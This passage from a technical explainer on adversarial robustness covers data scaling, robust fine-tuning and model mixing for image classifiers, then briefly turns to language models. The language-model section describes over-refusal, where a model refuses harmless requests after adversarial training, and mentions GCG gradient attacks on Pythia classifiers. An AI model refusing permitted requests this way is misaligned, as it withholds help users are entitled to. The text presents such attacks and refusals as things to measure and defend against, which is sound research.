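The learner has to estimate the averages μᵢ, which are about 1 in size. A simple method multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get one weight per feature, and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum.

Suppose that there are d = 1,000,000 features, each with an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of σ = 20. After a single training example, the weighted sum for a new input is typically 1,000,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 400,000, so the clean error is 0.6%. But the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 16. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can therefore shift the sum by 0.5 × 16 × 1,000,000 = 8,000,000, enough to flip almost every answer. With 100 examples, the noise in each weight falls from 20 to 2, the attacker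 can shift the sum by only about 900,000, and the robust error is about 1%.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d to be robust, whereas one example is enough for clean accuracy. No other method does much better, because with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, the expected robust error of any method is close to 50%, the same as always giving one answer. The conflict between the goals disappears in this task once the learner has estimated the averages accurately enough, whereas in the task of Tsipras and colleagues it remains however much data there is.

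The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any small change by rounding each feature. Robustness then needs no more examples than clean accuracy. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a rounding step alone made a network nearly as robust as the best of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Rounding does not give the same benefit on colour photographs.

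### How correct examples can raise the clean error

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with correct labels to the training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed why these pictures can make a network less accurate on unaltered ones when training data is limited, even though their labels are correct.

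Their simplest example predicts a number from three features using three weights. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this, and training picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight has moved towards the truth and the second away from it. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to

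1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75

The new example was correct, but it didn't determine how to divide the output between two features, and the preference for small weights divided it badly. Enough further examples would determine the division. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues reach a related conclusion for classifiers in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*: when data are scarce, the kind of preference built into training matters more as the perturbation budget grows.

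On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images, and they suggest that the loss could vanish with unlimited data. This suggestion extrapolates well beyond the 50,000 images they had. It also conflicts with the MNIST results of Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training became worse for clean accuracy as the amount of data increased.

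Unlabelled inputs can restore the lost accuracy. In the example, they show that the second feature varies much more than the first, so a mistake in its weight adds more error. Robust self-training uses this information by selecting, among all weights that fit both examples, those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear prediction without noise, the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

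### Photographs without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, had already applied robust self-training to networks. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled pictures.
2. Use this network to label the unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network with a robust loss, such as TRADES, on both sets.

The ordinary network is fragile, but in the second step it only has to label unattacked pictures, which it does well. In the task with a million features, the classifier trained on a single example correctly labels 99.4% of new inputs, so averaging 100 inputs with its labels works almost as well as averaging 100 with true labels.

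For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. They trained a classifier to recognise pictures that resemble the ten classes, kept the 50,000 best matches for each class, and removed any that were close to a test picture. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same pictures and compared several methods on a WideResNet-28-10 under 20 steps of PGD:

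| Training | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | none | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

The extra pictures raised clean and robust accuracy for both robust losses. They also help ordinary training, so a fair comparison uses networks trained on the same pictures. On that basis, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. The theorem for linear prediction guarantees no loss of accuracy, so it does not carry over fully to networks facing pixel changes of this size. It fits better for milder changes. With rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, robust self-training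 reached 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training on the labelled pictures.

Extra pictures improved robust accuracy almost as much without labels as with them. SVHN allows a direct comparison because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled pictures. At a budget of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured 75.3% robust accuracy without these pictures, 86.0% with the pictures but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), written at the same time, also found that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the gain from the same number of labelled ones. Adding more pictures had diminishing returns, and on CIFAR-10, 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000.

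### Generated photographs

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) replaced it with pictures from a generative model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and otherwise followed robust self-training. Their best results came from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can turn pure noise into a new picture.

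A generative model trained on the same 50,000 pictures can still help, because those pictures already suffice for accurate labelling and robust training needs more inputs on which to practise stability. Gowal and colleagues showed that the extra pictures need not be realistic to help. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million very blurry pictures from it. Training on batches of 20% blurry and 80% real pictures raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, about as much as switching to TRADES. Samples from a diffusion model did far better, and the best network reached 66.1% robust accuracy, compared with 57.1% for the previous best without outside data.

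Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training but changed the generator. People could not tell the new pictures from the old ones, but the new ones had a lower Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is 0 for a perfect match. The table gives results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

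| Training pictures | Passes of 50,000 pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2020) | 200 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| plus 100 million, older diffusion model (2021) | 2,000 | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| plus 1 million, newer diffusion model (2023) | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
| plus 50 million, newer diffusion model (2023) | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Training on 1 million of the newer images gave clean accuracy three percentage points higher than training on 100 million of the older ones, with nearly the same robust accuracy and a fifth as many training passes. The effect of increasing the newer images from 1 million to 50 million is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues also trained five times as long.

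Generated images are only a partial substitute for new photographs. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a generator trained only on the classifier's own training set raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. A generator trained on all of ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%, with most of the gain coming from photographs outside the classifier's training set.

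*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses images generated by a diffusion model as training data and also trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations. It reports consistent gains over adversarial training without this matching step.

### A formula for scale

By 2023 it was unclear how far more pictures and larger networks could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. They used seven sets of pictures, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65, and the networks saw almost every picture only once. All networks used TRADES with a weight of 5 and ten PGD steps. The researchers then fitted a formula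 for the loss on attacked test pictures:

loss = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is a floor that neither can lower. Picture quality enters through the other two quantities:

B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The remaining fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line converts the loss to robust accuracy:

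accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

According to the scaling law, the most efficient way to use more computation is to increase the number of parameters and the number of training images at about the same rate. By this standard, the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. With the same computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more than three times as many images reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than the larger network, and 93.11% clean accuracy.

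Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The generated images came from a set of 300 million, so some were repeated. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 3.0 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' best network, but its clean accuracy was only 0.4 points higher.

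### The plateau near 90%

The fitted values show what limits this network. The table applies them to its size and data, and then to some hypothetical cases.

| Case | Size term | Data term | Floor | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, FID 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74% |
| Ten times the parameters and pictures | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Original size, perfect pictures (FID 0) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 78% |
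| Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84% |
| Unlimited size and data, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The floor makes up about four fifths of the best network's predicted loss. Using a network ten times larger and ten times more training data takes a hundred times the computation and would help about as much as a perfect picture generator. Without better pictures, accuracy would level off at 84%.

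Even with perfect pictures, the curve approaches 90% very slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over 10^21 operations.

That figure depends on the power laws holding over nearly nine more factors of ten, the relationship between loss and accuracy staying linear far below the losses in the experiments, and the network design, loss function and training attack staying the same. The prediction for the best network is a fair check over a short distance, because that network used five times as many pictures as any in the fit, but it provides little evidence about 10^30. The 90% plateau is also approximate. A second formula,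 which describes the effect of poor pictures in more detail, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect pictures, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy under the same linear relationship. The estimate is best read as a reason not to rely on scale alone, since a better architecture or training method would change the curve.

### What people see in the attacked pictures

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from some attacked pictures no longer matching their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions first and then the originals. The team also gave the attacked versions to GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images.

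On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the participants and the network chose the same wrong class, so the attack had done more than blur the object. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looks like a dog.

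The 9.5% human error and the 7.3% of pictures that were invalid measure different things, because roughly three or four of the 9.5 points come from mistakes people also made on the unaltered versions. However, AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attacker who set out to change what people see might succeed more often, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand on MNIST. Three colleagues who know the data set well are also a small and unusual sample. The close match between 90.46% and the formula's 90% may therefore be partly luck.

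The study still lowers the target for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because a network could score 100% only by keeping labels that no longer fit the pictures. Without the 727 invalid pictures, the best network scores 79.49% and people would score an estimated 96.46%. Better training could in principle close this gap of about 17 points, rather than the 26 points between 73.71% and 100%.

### Scaling beyond small photographs

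Bartoldson and colleagues tested only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and they recommend repeating the analysis with larger images and other architectures. Later studies of scale address the question in different ways.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared existing image models, from ResNet-50 to a large version of DINOv2, under random changes, masks that cover part of the picture, and two collections of distorted or redrawn ImageNet pictures. The share of successful attacks fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. None of these attacks uses the model's gradient, so the trend was measured under much milder conditions than AutoAttack.

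*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) is closer in method. It adversarially trained spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes, until an attack called GCG succeeded less than 10% of the time. GCG uses gradients to find text that changes the model's answer. The computation needed grew as the 0.60 power of the number of parameters (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). It fell from about 0.3% of the computation used to build the language model for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

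This result is more hopeful than the estimate of 10^30 operations for CIFAR-10, but the two are compatible. The spam classifiers had to reach a fixed, attainable target, whereas the CIFAR-10 estimate is for gaining the last few points below a plateau. The spam classifiers also started from models that had already learned a great deal from other text, while the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch.

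*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that using more computation per answer after training also helped models that take both pictures and text resist strong attacks, provided that their training had prepared them to use it.

### Dividing a computing budget

For a WideResNet with TRADES, Bartoldson and colleagues' count of operations extends to any number k of attack steps:

operations ≈ 7,822 · N · D · (2k + 7) / 27

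The term 2k covers the forward and backward passes of the attack, and the 7 covers the rest of the training step. With ten attack steps (k = 10), the last factor is 1.

Picture quality is the first priority because it limits how low the error can go, and the developer only has to do the work of obtaining good pictures once. Real unlabelled photographs from the same source as the original pictures are the best choice if they exist. Otherwise, the best choice is pictures from the generator with the lowest FID. Every batch should still include a small share of original pictures. Wang and colleagues made them 30% of each batch when using one million generated pictures and 20% when using more.

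The numbers of parameters and pictures should then grow in proportion, so both should double when computation quadruples. If the finished network will run very often, a smaller one is worth the extra training. The formula predicts that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more computation if it trains on correspondingly more pictures.

Bartoldson and colleagues always used ten attack steps, so their formula cannot be used to choose the number of steps, but it can be used to estimate how much accuracy the computation saved by taking fewer steps could add. Going from ten steps to five saves 37% of the computation, enough to train on 1.6 times as many images. Those extra images would add only about 0.6 points of robust accuracy at the scale of their best network, and about 1.6 points for a network with 20 million parameters and 5 million images. Five steps are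 therefore better only if the weaker attack lowers robust accuracy by less than the extra images raise it. A developer can check this by training two small networks with equal computation, one with five steps and one with ten, and comparing them under AutoAttack.

Using too little compute on the attack during training can waste the compute used for everything else. When *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* replaced the gradient-based attack in training with one that inserts random text, no model reached the target, regardless of size.

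## Adding robustness to a model that is already accurate

Training a robust network from scratch takes a lot of computation, and the network is still less accurate on clean images than an ordinary one. Many developers already have an accurate network and need to keep most of its accuracy. They can train it further on images altered to cause errors, or leave it unchanged and combine its predictions with those of a robust network.

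### What fine-tuning does to learned features

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the parameters of an accurate network and continues with adversarial training, usually for fewer epochs and with smaller steps. This is meant to preserve what the network has learned about clean images. But the worst-case loss still weakens any feature an attacker can reverse, even if clean accuracy depends on it.

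In *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-34-10 normally on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, reaching 95.37% clean accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning for 20 epochs at a budget of 8/255 reduced this to 87.54%, barely above the 87.14% of a network trained adversarially from scratch.

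They also compared the network's representations of clean test pictures before and after fine-tuning. A representation here is the list of values in the network's last internal layer. The average cosine similarity between the old and new lists was 0.753, or an angle of about 41 degrees. This measures how far the network drifted, because the similarity was exactly 1 when fine-tuning began. The network trained from scratch had a similarity of only 0.255 to the ordinary network, but this figure is not very informative, because nothing makes two networks with different random starting points put the same feature in the same place on the list. Their similarity can be low even if both have learned equally useful features.

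### Holding representations near the original

Suzuki and colleagues' method, ARREST, limits this drift in two ways. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network and adds a penalty to the loss:

ARREST loss = L(θ, x′, y) + λ · d( h(x′), h₀(x) )

Here h(x′) is the current network's representation of the attacked picture, and h₀(x) is the frozen copy's representation of the clean one, so ARREST's target stays fixed during training. The distance d is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity, and λ is 50. TRADES also compares attacked and clean pictures, but it takes both outputs from the current network, so they can drift together away from the original network's outputs.

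The other part, noisy replay, measures the angle by which the network's representation of each clean picture has moved. If the angle exceeds a threshold, 30 degrees in the main experiments, the program trains on a copy with random noise instead of an attacked copy. Raising the threshold favours robustness over clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues used noisy replay only in the first ten epochs to limit the loss of robustness. When they replayed clean pictures without noise, the network stayed accurate but did not become robust at all.

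| Training | Similarity to original | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.37 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 0.255 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.753 | 87.54 | 48.74 |
| Fine-tuning with the penalty | 0.894 | 88.52 | 50.20 |
| Fine-tuning with noisy replay | 0.764 | 88.94 | 48.63 |
| ARREST (both) | 0.901 | 90.24 | 50.20 |

ARREST recovers 2.7 of the 7.8 points of clean accuracy that plain fine-tuning loses and gains 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Preserving the representations doesn't fully explain these gains. Noisy replay alone barely raises their similarity to the original representations, yet it improves clean accuracy more than the penalty does, perhaps because the network trains on fewer attacked pictures.

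The comparison with training from scratch probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. The 44.04% in the table is also RobustBench's figure for an old model by Mądry and colleagues, which other training settings could improve on. With a ResNet-18, plain fine-tuning had only 1.2 points higher robust accuracy than training from scratch, and 0.6 points lower clean accuracy. ARREST was still better than both, with 86.63% clean and 46.14% robust accuracy.

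Constraining the network's representation worked better than constraining its final output, which gave 87.45% clean and 49.62% robust accuracy without noisy replay. Adding the extra pictures that Carmon and colleagues had collected also helped, raising ARREST to 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy. Robust self-training on the same pictures reached 91.62% and 54.81%.

On CIFAR-100, ARREST had 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, while adversarial training from scratch had 59.59% and 22.86%. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) reached 60.38% and 28.86%, so it is a better choice than ARREST for someone who needs robustness more than clean accuracy.

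### Changing only a few parameters

Freezing most of the network might be a simpler way to protect its accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) tested this on image networks already trained on ImageNet. In one, ViT-B, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size during adversarial training.

Their method, SAFT, runs adversarial training for one epoch and averages the absolute gradient of each parameter. It then selects the parameters with the largest averages, nominally the top 5%, and fine-tunes only those. In ViT-B, it updates 3.1 million of the 85.2 million parameters. The robust accuracies in the table are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

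| Network and data | Clean, before | All parameters: clean | All parameters: robust | SAFT: clean | SAFT: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26 | 85.04 | 41.16 | 82.55 | 41.61 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49 | 83.09 | 40.53 | 78.13 | 38.47 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26 | 72.00 | 35.92 | 67.37 | 33.20 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10 | 64.14 | 22.58 | 62.60 | 21.80 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 80.94 | 58.82 | 14.92 | 54.40 | 14.34 |

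SAFT's clean accuracy is 1.5 to 5 points lower than full fine-tuning's in every comparison. Evidently, changing few parameters can still change the network's behaviour substantially. The parameters with the largest adversarial gradients also matter for clean pictures. When Wang and colleagues set the 5% of parameters with the largest such gradients to zero in a fully fine-tuned ViT-B, clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82% and accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%. Setting a random 5% to zero reduced these accuracies only to 81.83% and 39.48%. Wang and colleagues suggest that SAFT loses clean accuracy because freezing the other parameters leaves too little freedom to fit clean pictures.

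SAFT's results also depend on the loss. With TRADES, which includes a separate term for clean images, SAFT reached 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy on ViT-B, while updating all parameters gave 86.24% and 41.38%. With MART, SAFT was about five points worse on clean images and about four points worse under AutoAttack.

SAFT's main benefit is lower memory use, because it stores optimiser data only for the selected parameters. Peak memory for ViT-B fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, but training took just as long because SAFT still computes every gradient. SAFT was also more robust than LoRA, a common way to save memory by training small added matrices. On TinyImageNet, LoRA had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 55.53%, but only 4.89% robust accuracy. For developers who prioritise clean accuracy, limiting the drift in representations looks more promising than limiting the number of parameters.

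### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Mixing avoids the problem of lost features because it leaves the accurate model unchanged. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an accurate model and a robust model on the same picture and average their class probabilities:

p_mix(x) = (1 − α) · p_acc(x) + α · p_rob(x)

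The mixture picks the class with the highest average probability. The accurate model usually has no robustness, so an attacker can make it give any wrong class a probability near 1. This adds at most 1 − α to the wrong class's average, which a sufficiently confident robust model can outweigh if α is at least 1/2. Averaging the models' raw scores would not give this protection, because raw scores have no upper limit.

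How confident does the robust model have to be? Call the difference between its two highest probabilities its lead. In the worst case, the accurate model puts all its probability on one wrong class, which costs the right class 1 − α. The robust model makes up for this if α times its lead is at least as large, so the condition is

lead ≥ (1 − α) / α

If the robust model picks the right class by at least this lead everywhere within the perturbation budget, no attack within that budget can change the mixture's answer. On clean pictures, if the accurate model is certain of the right class, it can correct any mistake the robust model makes with a lead below the same threshold.

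The method therefore needs a robust model that has large leads when it is right under attack and small leads when it is wrong on clean pictures. Bai and colleagues measured the average leads of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Right, clean | Wrong, clean | Right, AutoAttack | Wrong, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.982 | 0.698 | none right | 0.986 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

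The adversarially trained network has the required pattern, with 0.774 against 0.434. The medians are further apart, at 0.933 and 0.378. The ordinary network must have the smaller weight because it is most confident when an attack causes it to misclassify an input.

### A worked example with two classes

Suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog", and we have three pictures of cats. The table shows the probability of "cat" from each model and from mixtures with two values of α. A prediction is correct if this probability is above 0.5.

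| Picture | Accurate model | Robust model | Mixture, α = 0.6 | Mixture, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.576 | 0.473 |
| Attacked, robust model confident | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.544 | 0.678 |
| Attacked, robust model less confident | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.454 | 0.565 |

With α = 0.6, the threshold for the lead is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. On the clean picture, the robust model wrongly prefers "dog" by 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the accurate model corrects it:

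0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.576

On the next picture, an attack has fooled the accurate model, but the robust model prefers "cat" by 0.80 and the mixture is still right:

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.544

The last picture shows how the mixture loses robustness. The robust model alone would classify it correctly, but its lead of 0.50 is below the threshold. Raising α to 0.75 lowers the threshold to 0.33, so the mixture gets this picture right but the clean one wrong. The value of α works like a trade-off weight, except that changing it requires no training.

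### Choosing the weight for each picture

Bai and colleagues then replaced the fixed α with a small network that takes internal values from both models and outputs an α for each picture. They call the full method adaptive smoothing. They also prove that some function α(x) makes the mixture right whenever either model is right. That function depends on whether the accurate model's answer is correct, which nobody knows for a new picture, so the theorem doesn't show how well a trained network can do.

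Both base models stay frozen while the mixing network trains on clean and attacked images. Some of the attacks are designed to lower α, which would give the accurate model more influence.

For CIFAR-100, the mixture combined a ResNet-152 first trained on a large version of ImageNet with a WideResNet-70-16 that another team had trained on generated images. It had 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the robust model already had 93.25% clean accuracy. The mixture raised this to 95.23%, while robust accuracy fell from 70.69% to 68.06%.

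In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) returned to a fixed α and instead improved the probabilities, without training a network. They round the accurate model's output so that its most likely class gets probability 1. This raises the model's confidence on clean images and does little harm under attack, where its wrong answers already have probabilities close to 1.

For the robust model, they want to widen the gap between its confidence when right and its confidence when wrong. They rescale its scores for each picture to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call the result z. They then compute

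u = GELU(z + c)

new score = s · sign(u) · |u|^p

GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. A power above 1 then shrinks small values and enlarges large ones. These steps change the robust model's influence in the mixture but rarely its own answers, because the order of the classes almost always stays the same.

The numbers s, p and c come from a search over 512 combinations. For each combination, the program sets α so that the robust model keeps a large enough lead on 98.5% of the attacked pictures it classifies correctly. It then picks the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust model's mistakes on clean pictures too confident for the accurate model to correct. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures for the search took about an hour on one graphics processor, and the search took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

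| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 91.38 | 0.00 |
| Robust model | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 |

MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. Its expected error is lower than the robust model's if attackers alter less than 90% of the inputs. Adaptive smoothing is better than MixedNUTS only if they alter less than about 41%. On ImageNet the gain is smaller. MixedNUTS makes 12% fewer errors than the robust model on clean inputs and 2.6% more under attack.

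### What a mixture costs

Every input must pass through two models, and adaptive smoothing adds a third network. The extra computation can be modest because an accurate model can be much smaller than a robust one. Bai and colleagues report increases as low as 24.79% over the robust model alone. Averaging the parameters of two models, a method used mostly to handle changed conditions, would avoid the extra computation but generally requires models with the same design and starting point.

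A mixture is larger than a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. To test this, Bai and colleagues trained a TRADES network as large as the mixture, and it did no better than one of the usual size. They had not adjusted the training settings for the larger network, though, so a single network of that size might still match the mixture with better settings.

Testing the mixture is harder than testing a single model because an attack on the accurate model may leave the robust one unaffected, and the reverse is also common. In the ResNet-18 experiments with a fixed α above 0.55, attacks on either model alone did less damage than an attack using the whole mixture's gradient. Tests that target only one model would therefore make the mixture look more robust than it is.

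With adaptive smoothing, an attacker can also target the network that sets α. In an earlier CIFAR-100 experiment, Bai and colleagues trained this network against PGD attacks that had no access to its gradient. The mixture kept 40.04% accuracy under the same kind of attack, but only 23.78% under a version of AutoAttack designed to also lower α. Training against stronger attacks on the whole mixture raised the 23.78% to 32.80%, but lowered clean accuracy from 83.99% to 80.90%.

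MixedNUTS presents a different difficulty because it rounds the accurate model's output. Rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives a standard gradient attack no useful information. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted AutoAttack to get around the rounding. A developer who builds a new mixture likewise needs to adapt the attack to it before trusting its robust accuracy.

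### Filtering small variations

Both mixing methods need a good robust model. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) improve such a model after training, without using a second model. They reason that adversarial training weakens fragile features but does not remove them, and that what remains is mostly small variations around each feature's average. These variations are so common that they carry little information about the label, but an attacker can still use them.

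The program runs the training pictures through the finished network once. For each channel (one of the feature maps inside a layer), it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values just before the activation function. It then adds a filter at each of these places:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ k · σ, and a otherwise

Suppose that μ = 0.5, σ = 2 and k = 0.25. The filter replaces every value between 0 and 1 with 0.5. If an attack moves a value from 0.9 to 0.3, the next layer receives 0.5 both times, so the change has no effect. But the filter enlarges small changes that cross the edge of the band. A move from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output from 0.5 to 1.01. The method can help only if the blocked changes outweigh these jumps.

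The table shows how k affects two networks of the same design type, tested with a PGD variant from AutoAttack.

| k | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: attacked | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 93.27 | 73.87 | 73.58 | 52.24 |
| 0.15 | 93.27 | 74.40 | 73.24 | 53.38 |
| 0.25 | 93.24 | 74.74 | 72.82 | 53.92 |
| 0.35 | 93.04 | 74.55 | 71.74 | 52.92 |
| 0.50 | 92.37 | 72.37 | 61.78 | 43.06 |

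On CIFAR-10, setting k to 0.25 raises accuracy under attack by 0.87 points and lowers clean accuracy almost not at all. A wider filter starts to remove information that the network needs, and this happens at a smaller width on ImageNet. The filter does not make an ordinary network robust, so it can't replace adversarial training.

Some of the measured gain may not be real, because the filter's slope is zero inside the band, which hides the gradient from the attack. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that accuracy also improved under attacks that use no gradients, and that attacks designed around the filter removed only a small part of the gain. However, their best CIFAR-10 model keeps 73.10% accuracy under RobustBench's stronger attack, slightly below the unfiltered network's 73.71% under AutoAttack.

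### Image-text models

OpenAI's CLIP model has one network for images and one for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training on a very large collection of captioned images brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. CLIP can then classify images into classes it was not specifically trained on by comparing an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. Fine-tuning CLIP to be robust on one set of classes can make it less accurate on others.

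TeCoA, a method by Chengzhi Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes the image network on attacked ImageNet pictures, using the text embeddings of the class names as targets. This ties the training to ImageNet's labels. FARE, a later method by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels and instead minimises

FARE loss = max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

As in ARREST, h₀ is the frozen original network, but in FARE the distance is the whole loss. The clean picture is one of the allowed x′, so a small loss also keeps clean embeddings near their old values. If all embeddings have length 1 and the largest distance for a picture is r, its similarity to any phrase changes by at most r. No attack within the budget can then change an answer whose similarity originally exceeded every other answer's by more than 2r. This holds for every list of classes, which helps explain why FARE keeps more accuracy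 than TeCoA on image collections other than ImageNet.

### Language models

For a language model, the counterparts of clean accuracy include how well it does ordinary tasks and how often it answers harmless requests. Adversarial training usually aims to make the model refuse harmful requests even after an attacker has altered them. A model that refuses every request would meet this aim perfectly, just as the classifier that outputs "dog" for every picture is perfectly stable.

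Training only on attacked harmful requests pushes a model toward unnecessary refusals, because the loss never penalises them. Adding ordinary conversations with helpful answers gives the loss a term for clean inputs, which does penalise them. Tests of general knowledge may not reveal whether this has worked, since few of their questions look dangerous. XSTest, a public test set, includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Comparing refusal rates on such prompts before and after training measures any increase in unnecessary refusals.

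## Training for stability to noise, blur and changed conditions

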